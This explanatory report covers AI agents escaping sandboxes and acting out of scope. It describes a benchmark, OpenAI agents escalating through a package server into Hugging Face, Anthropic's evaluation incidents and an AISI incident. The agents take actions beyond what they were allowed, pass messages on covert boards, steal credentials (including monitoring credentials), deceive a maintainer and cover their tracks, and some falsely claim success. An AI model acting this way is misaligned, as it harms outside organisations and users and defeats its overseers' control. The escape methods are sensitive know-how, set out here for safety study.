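| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5m | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
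| GPT-5 | 2.5m | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5m | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100m | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100m | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100m | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100m | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Even in the first group, GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 escaped on every attempt at the six easiest tasks. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that weaknesses like the ones in those tasks easily arise in developers' tools and in hastily built agent prototypes.

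Scores of 0% need more caution than scores of 100%. By the paper's 95% confidence intervals, a model that fails all five attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%. An attacker can also try more than five times, and many of the early runs cost around $1. If a model had a one-in-five chance of escaping on each independent attempt, its chance of escaping at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, for roughly $10.

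A larger token budget for a single attempt also helps. Among the original models, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the overall success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Not every task followed this pattern. On some, a model needed a minimum amount of uninterrupted work before it could succeed, and on others it might do better with several short attempts.

The paper's main text reports an overall success rate of 0.49 for Opus 4.5, while the full table has 0.52. Both are consistent with 44 successes, out of the 90 planned attempts in the text and out of 84 in the table. Errors interrupted 13 of the model's attempts, and the table apparently leaves some of them out. The table also shows that Opus 4.5 escaped at least once on 10 of the 18 tasks, or 56%. That share is higher because a task counts if any of its five attempts succeeds.

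There is another mismatch at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale. According to the text, no early model succeeded at either level, but the table lists two successes for Opus 4.5 in five attempts at one level 5 task. The researchers had caught Opus 4.5 using a different weakness from the planted one in that task, which may be why the text leaves these successes out.

### Refusals and unplanned routes

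A low score can reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Reluctance may also explain the result, since the transcripts show that GPT-5.2 stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures and used language that looked like a refusal in about 46% of its runs. The original Claude models kept going until they reached the token limit. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 70% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed.

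Finding the weakness was often the slow part. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 what kind of flaw a container had, its success rate on the harder tasks doubled and it used far fewer tokens. Such hints helped GPT-5 find the easier escapes sooner but barely changed its overall results.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unplanned escape routes. Two of them would have let a model reach the flag even if the container's restrictions had been perfect, because the virtual machine accepted logins over its internal network and the software that created it had left well-known default credentials in place. One model guessed the default password. Another identified the default key as public, fetched it and logged in.

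The other two routes went through the kernel. On one level 5 task, a model ignored the difficult flaw that the researchers had planted and used an easier one in the same old version of Linux. On another, Opus 4.5 used an old flaw other than the planted one to become root inside the container, then escaped using a powerful kernel capability that the task had left enabled. It did this even though a folder it could read contained a ready-made exploit for the planted flaw.

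The researchers closed all four routes by changing the login settings, removing an unneeded kernel feature and withdrawing a capability. AISI points out that the system had these gaps even though its designers were thinking about security. A company setting up an agent for accounting work is unlikely to read the transcripts as closely as AISI did, so a similar gap could last much longer.

### Results with newer models

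Within two months of the paper's first publication, Anthropic and OpenAI had released several stronger models, and Marchand and colleagues updated their results. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once on each of the 18 tasks, with 76 successes in 90 attempts. The newer models had forty times as many tokens per attempt as the earlier group, so the increase in escapes reflects both better models and more tokens, and the totals in the table cannot separate the two effects.

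Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, so the experts' ratings do not always match how hard tasks are for a model. Level 4 contains only two tasks, both about orchestration, and no other model in the table solved either.

The table has no results for later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5.1. The researchers think Mythos Preview has already saturated the public tasks, so those tasks would be of little use for measuring how much the later models have improved on it. AISI has kept a private set of tests for its own evaluations.

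In the original runs, every escape used an already documented weakness. Marchand and colleagues concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still appropriate isolation for the models of the time. But each task offered the model a known weakness, which gave it little reason to search for a new one, so the lack of new discoveries is weak evidence that models could not make them. Marchand and colleagues also cite an AI agent that found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in 2024. A better test would give models a fully patched, carefully configured container and a large budget.

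The same paper advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. The two positions are compatible, because a container can be adequate if it is well configured and kept patched, but developers should not assume that it is without checking. SharedRoot strengthens the case for caution, since its kernel flaw had been public for only about five weeks.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended with a broken sandbox. Typically the model damaged its environment early in the attempt and could not continue. A broken sandbox also ended 65% of Opus 4.6's failed attempts, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The success rates may therefore understate what these models could do in a sturdier test environment.

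Across the newer models, the researchers counted 75 of these crashes. In 57 of them, the model broke something in or around the container, such as its own shell. In the other 18, the virtual machine that hosted the container stopped responding, usually after the model had attacked the kernel. The benchmark scored those 18 as failures because the agent never submitted the flag, but a failed escape can still do serious damage outside the container. On Ana's server, a crash like those 18 would have taken down the machine for all forty employees.

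A crash of that kind would also be easy to notice. The benchmark had no monitoring or intrusion detection, and the agents had no need to be discreet, so its success rates do not estimate how often a model would escape a monitored container. An administrator alerted at the first sign of a kernel attack might stop the agent before its next attempt, though some of the easiest escapes take very few steps and would leave little time to react.

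## How OpenAI's agents left their test environment in 2026

In SandboxEscapeBench, researchers tell a model to break out of a container. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment without being told to. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. Looking for the answers, they broke into OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates many of the steps to the minute, so readers can usually compare the agents' access before and after each one.

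### One server that the containers could all reach

OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a separate container that had a shell, Python, a web browser and a way to install software. Separate controls governed the container's network connections, and the containers used for ExploitGym could not connect to the internet directly. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

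Installing software usually means downloading packages from public servers. To avoid giving every container access to those servers, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory could fetch it from the internet, store a copy and pass it on. For some other tasks, agents could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache, under central controls.

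This arrangement removed the containers' outside connections, as least privilege recommends, but let Artifactory keep its own. It was safe only as long as Artifactory sent out only the requests that OpenAI intended. An agent that could make Artifactory send other requests could use it as a confused deputy to reach the internet.

OpenAI also gave many workloads the same credential for Artifactory. An agent only needs to read packages to install them, and OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential in its timetable, but agents could also store files with it. Agents that shared the credential could read each other's files, so they could communicate even though containers kept their processes apart.

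### Notes on the package server

The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to an agent on this server dates from 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach the Google Drive files it needed. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried server-side request forgery, which makes a server send a request the attacker could not send directly. The attack failed but accidentally left a file on Artifactory. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a file from a protein database, deliberately left a note there asking others to upload it. By 13 May more agents had found such notes and were adding their own.

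The agents used a valid credential and exploited no flaw to write the notes, so they gained no new privileges. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these training environments, so the notes were out of scope, and excessive permissions made them possible. By contrast, the failed attack of 8 May was an attempt at privilege escalation by an agent with an ordinary office task.

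On 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a forged request let these agents send web requests through Artifactory. They had previously had no internet connection. This was privilege escalation through a confused deputy. It was also a sandbox escape, because the network block was one of the sandbox's barriers.

OpenAI had already given agents in another research workload access to the web through WebCache. On the same day, they found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. Nobody had given the agents permission to use those users' accounts, so this was horizontal escalation. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July intrusion.

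Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed some cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know the board existed or understand why the communication mattered.

### From an ordinary credential to an administrator's

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens. Starting from the shared credential, they used the flaw to get an administrator's token. Within 22 minutes they had also created two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins, add-on programs that run as part of Artifactory, and by 29 June they could run commands on the server under Artifactory's own account.

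*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes this as a single flaw that let agents run code. OpenAI's technical report separates two steps. The first was vertical escalation through a software flaw. The second needed no further flaw once the agents had the token, because it used a feature that Artifactory offers its administrators.

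A credential with fewer rights would probably not have prevented this, but withholding the credential from workloads that did not need it would have kept more agents from reaching the flaw.

### Warnings before the restart

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

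Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did not miss this one, since its responders had identified much of what the agents were doing. The alert may have been easy to misjudge because scanning for services can be part of the assigned work in a hacking evaluation, but no one had assigned Artifactory as a target.

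Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account, plugins and file stores that nobody had authorised, and concluded that someone had compromised the server at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt copy running early on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed token route, limited the kinds of request agents could send and reported the flaw to JFrog. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed.

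OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The repairs had closed the known route from ordinary user to administrator, but Artifactory still had an internet connection, and agents could still send it requests. Removing the shared credential was also less effective than it should have been, because Artifactory accepted some requests without a login. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server. That afternoon they started a new message board, again without logging in, by writing messages in folder names. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used a board between 7 and 13 July.

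Two days was a quick turnaround for a compromised server, but it left little time to find out why the agents had attacked it or what else they could reach. A team that knew about the internet access in May, the network activity in June and the administrator accounts in July would have had good reason to pause the evaluations for longer. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

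Greenblatt's count comes from an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

### Root on the virtual machine

On 9 July an agent gained root on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and later that night a second agent did the same independently. This was both vertical escalation and a sandbox escape, because each agent went from controlling processes inside the sandbox to controlling the machine around it. The second agent then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. Root on the virtual machine was evidently not enough to switch those controls off. The agent got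 past them by exploiting Artifactory, which could make the connection for it.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models exploited the package server, then escalated their privileges and moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The technical report gives a less orderly sequence, in which agents had already reached an outside website on 8 July, the day before any of them had root on the virtual machine. Their first internet access therefore did not depend on root.

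The agents took longer to regain administrator rights on Artifactory, where the July repairs had blocked one way of getting those rights. On 9 July the rebuilt server gave the agents year-long access tokens even though they had not logged in, but their later attempts to become administrators failed. On 13 July, a week after the repairs, they used another unknown flaw, in how Artifactory processed a type of software package, to run code on the server. They then stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens and forged an administrator's token with it.

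Agents also tried to use Artifactory against the evaluation itself. From 9 July, they got it to store their own container image (the package of files from which a container starts) under the name of one of the evaluation's trusted images. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

On the same day, the agents gained two footholds outside OpenAI. They exploited an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, for a related evaluation called CyberGym, and gained root access inside the customer's container. They did not reach Modal's own platform, and Modal confirmed that its isolation had held. The agents also found leaked credentials in a public archive for a user's account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they used the account to store files and stolen credentials.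 Both were escalations because the agents had no right to the container or the account, but in each case they gained one customer's access and no control over the provider.

### Four days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open the datasets its users upload. The workers run in containers under Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. OpenAI's report has enough detail to reconstruct most of how the agents moved through this system. Times are in UTC.

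| When | Access before | Access gained | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | The public internet, by way of Artifactory | Write access to Hugging Face with 14 users' exposed credentials | Horizontal escalation |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The ability to upload a dataset as one of those users | Files on a production worker, including secrets | Escalation through a confused deputy |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The same, plus the secrets | Commands on a production worker | Escalation through a software flaw |
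| 11 July, evening | Commands on several workers | Root on a production node | Vertical escalation and container escape |
| Around midnight | A worker's own account token | An administrator's view of a cluster, without the right to change it | An excessive grant, then escalation with the credential it exposed |
| Early on 12 July | Access from the compromised workers | A new container with full access to its host, in another cluster | Lateral movement and vertical escalation |
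| 12 July, 22:59 | A stolen key to the company's private network | Internal code repositories | Lateral movement |

The second step closely resembles the accident at Tymshare, except that the worker read a file instead of writing to one. The worker was allowed to read its own files and the agent was not, but the agent's dataset specified which file the worker would read. The agent had credentials for Hugging Face's production systems before it had run any commands there. It posted them on the message board, where agents in other evaluations picked them up.

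The agents needed another eleven and a half hours and a second flaw to run commands. This flaw was a template injection, in which a program treats part of its input as instructions. Less than 13 hours after their first command, the agents had administrative and host-level access across several clusters. Willison describes the result as cluster administrator access on more than one cluster. The technical report describes narrower access, with a read-only, administrator-level view of one cluster and a privileged container in another. That is still system-level access, because the container had its host's whole file system attached and so was barely isolated from the host.

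In total, agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained root on at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards repeated some of the steps.

One of those GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the node underneath. It could use them to read information about that node and the worker's own container, but Kubernetes denied its requests for broader lists of what was in the cluster and for the secrets stored there. The experimental model's agent got further from a similar starting point because the account token on its worker allowed it to read a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to the company's clusters. A program that opens datasets has no obvious need for that secret. The node's credentials gave slightly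 more access than necessary and the worker's account gave much more, which explains much of the difference in how far each agent could go.

After that, the agents relied more on stolen credentials than on new flaws. Hugging Face allowed connections to its private code only from its own network. The agents took a key to that network from a cluster's stored secrets and used it to enrol the container on Modal as if it were one of the company's own machines. The restriction did not keep the container out because a valid key was enough to join the network.

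On 13 July, the agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The change never reached a release or the production systems. But opening the request triggered an automatic process that ran the agents' code, so the merge requirement protected the build machines less than it protected the product.

### Hugging Face's own account

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible for the attack. The disclosure outlines how a malicious dataset led to code running on a worker, then access to a node, and then movement into several clusters over a weekend. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, had detected the intrusion.

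When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that a weekend alert had previously taken longer.

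A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face had recovered most of the evidence from logs on the hijacked Modal container while trying to stop the intrusion, and matched those logs with its own records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of these actions, shows a spike on 11 July, when the agents first ran commands on a worker.

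That total begins more than two days before the first production worker returned any files, and it includes answers that agents submitted to their evaluation as well as commands, so not all of the actions were attacks on Hugging Face. It also covers only the actions that the company could recover. Hugging Face relies on OpenAI's statement for the escape from OpenAI's environment, so its timeline supports OpenAI's account of only the second half of the incident.

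The two companies largely agree about the damage. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluations, and some operational records of searches. It found no changes to its users' public models or datasets. OpenAI adds that agents copied some private material into public datasets, where other people could have found it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later reconstruction from public evidence, reports that agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation.

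### The kernel flaw and the second cluster

Nobody at OpenAI had connected any of this with its own agents, and the evaluations continued. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by identities associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained much more access to OpenAI's systems.

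Some of the agents were running commands inside a container that hosted Artifactory. They noticed that the node's Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw, downloaded an exploit and adapted it to that node. At 15:59 they gained root access to the node, which was a local privilege escalation and a container escape in one step. A kernel update would have closed this route.

In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model found the signing key that earlier agents had stolen. The earlier agents had left it, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. The key still worked, and the new agents used it to make themselves administrators again. Short-lived tokens offer little protection against someone who holds the key that signs them. To stop the new agents from using the key, OpenAI would have had to replace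 it, but it did not yet know about the theft.

Agents later became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's test environments. Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk describes a single chain in which agents used the kernel flaw to get root on one machine, then used service accounts with too many permissions to take over the cluster. OpenAI's technical report describes the two runs separately and places the cluster takeover after the second. In both accounts, the agents gained control of one machine through the kernel flaw and much wider access through excessive permissions or reusable credentials.

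According to the timetable, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage at 14:43, more than an hour before they became root on the node. They did this with credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An attacker could try to use those credentials against the tool. The agents also stole tokens for an automated build system.

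Some limits only delayed the agents. They failed at first to attach a copy of a node's disk to a container they had created, but succeeded shortly afterwards with a second container. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved an evaluation task in the intended way, by writing a working exploit for the software it had been given.

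### How the two companies found the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

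OpenAI said in its statement the next day that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems several days earlier. Without Hugging Face's announcement and records, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done there.

OpenAI's responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing what the agents had built. They shut down six groups of containers, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outside connections from the research containers and removed Artifactory from that environment, ahead of a wider redesign. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the experimental model's family, but they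 later found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

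## Acting out of bounds when no barrier stands in the way

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a package server before they could reach the internet. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI first spoke publicly about them, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar escapes. It found models that had broken into real organisations without needing to escape. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

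These cases depend on the difference between what an agent can reach and what it is authorised to do. An agent can reach any system that its requests get through to, but attacking that system requires permission from both the people who set the task and the people who own the system. The organisers of a capture-the-flag exercise usually build the targets themselves, so they can give both permissions. They can't do this for other people's systems on the open internet, so nothing in Anthropic's prompts could have authorised an attack on a company that knew nothing about the exercise.

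### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The AI agent that did the search missed a set of runs that also had a connection. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, and discovered a fourth incident from January among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

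The four incidents cover seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, on tests built by the company Irregular. In every prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration had broken the command for doing so. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it found a stranger's machine, read a password stored there and used it to become an administrator. It collected more credentials and read one person's personal information before it ran out of tokens. Only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned the possibility that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise.

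Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's web application during an exercise, even though it recognised that the target was real. The exercise's intended target was a fictional company with nearly the same name. After failing to find the flag there, the model discovered the real company's application and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

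An internal research model lost its target when the test system automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model found the internet, spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether it was real, and concluded that it was a sealed copy of the entire internet. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, which it took for another contestant's target. It later recognised that the company was real, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

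Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to get a phone number, and money to pay for one, before it found a free email service that worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

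Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026, and it never seriously reconsidered. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted actors.

None of these models committed a sandbox escape, because nothing blocked their connection to the internet. The system allowed the connection but nobody had granted it, so it was in E but not in G. Using it therefore fits the definition of escalation through a misconfiguration, though only barely, since the models just had to send a request. The break-ins are clearer cases of escalation, because the owners had protected those systems with passwords and logins, however weak, and each model gained access that no owner had granted.

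### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that its models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones after Anthropic told them they were offline. In September, it judged the models more harshly, blaming biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. The misconfiguration is still the immediate cause on both accounts, because the incidents could not have happened on machines that were really offline.

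Much of the new evidence comes from resampling. The researchers stop a transcript just before a harmful action, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue from there many times. In longer replays, another Claude model simulates the responses of outside systems, so no real systems are affected. If changing a piece of evidence changes how often the model attacks, that evidence probably influences its behavior. A weakness of this method is that the model still sees its own earlier misconduct and may simply continue the pattern.

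Signs that the internet was real had surprisingly little effect on whether Mythos 5 went ahead with the PyPI plan. Adding such signs just before it committed to the plan made it much more likely to write that its target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

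The model could read the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. So a written instruction can lose its effect within a few steps, even when the model would have obeyed it right after reading it.

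The research model's decision to stop was the most reassuring part of the July account, which pointed out that the newest of the three models had behaved best. Replays suggest that this was partly luck. When restarted from the point where it had originally backed off, the model backed off again within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays. In one experiment, however, the researchers gave it a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it with a valid reason. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for this kind of exit, but Anthropic's harness had no working one.

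Opus 4.7 poses a different problem, because it already accepted that the company was real. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. It usually reasoned that the company probably had an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was accessible from the exercise network. When they asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

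The replays show how often Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site under different conditions:

| What the researchers added | Only read from the site | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record for an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
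| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a sentence about permission changed behaviour much more than adding further proof that the company existed, which had almost no effect. This supports the statement in Anthropic's July account that a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. It doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, though. A human tester who found a live company with hundreds of users would be expected to ask someone before deleting an account, but doubts about ownership or authorisation appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

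Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review that appeared in October, is no substitute for that investigation because it is based only on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

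### Newer models in simulated versions

Replays start from a transcript that has already gone wrong, so Anthropic also built tests that start from the beginning. In one, the model gets a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, and the only solution lies outside the stated scope. The researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Another test uses ordinary software and data work that the model cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

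| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is far worse than its successors in the first column. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's chart.

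A low figure in one column doesn't imply a low figure in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. The comparison is rough, because the model is asked to attack something in only one of the tests. Still, a developer who has trained a model to stay inside its sandbox can't assume that the model will also avoid harming outsiders when the sandbox is open.

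The rates in the first column probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real work resembles these scenarios. Whenever a model did severe harm, its reasoning correctly described at least part of the setting as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. This only partly excuses the harm, because the same model had been wrong about what was fake when it was on the real internet.

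Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found a likely contributor. It had prepared some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable and there were weak signs that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version given broader training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

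### A test with internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month, but without a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* contrasts it with the earlier incidents because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, on two simulated networks. To find out what the models could do at their best, AISI let them download tools from the internet, as a human attacker could, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two,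 in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

These agents had clearer instructions than Anthropic's agents did. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not told them how they could use the internet or that they should avoid manipulating people. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within scope. However, agents went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

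In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people malicious files and planted instructions for their AI coding tools to pick up. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

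A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

According to AISI, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. Internet access was part of G this time, and anyone can open a GitHub account and propose a change to a public project, so most of what Mythos 5 did was out of scope without being escalation. It would have become escalation if the code had given the agent access to somebody's machine. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to escalation when it reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, because the credential belonged to that other agent.

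Even the simplest form of least privilege would have helped here. The task needed a way to download tools, but AISI granted access to the whole internet. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

AISI then examined how much better information would have changed the outcome. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its older history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

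After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after all 16 it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. As with Opus 4.7, an explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence about who the target was, but three attacks despite the prohibition is still a poor result.

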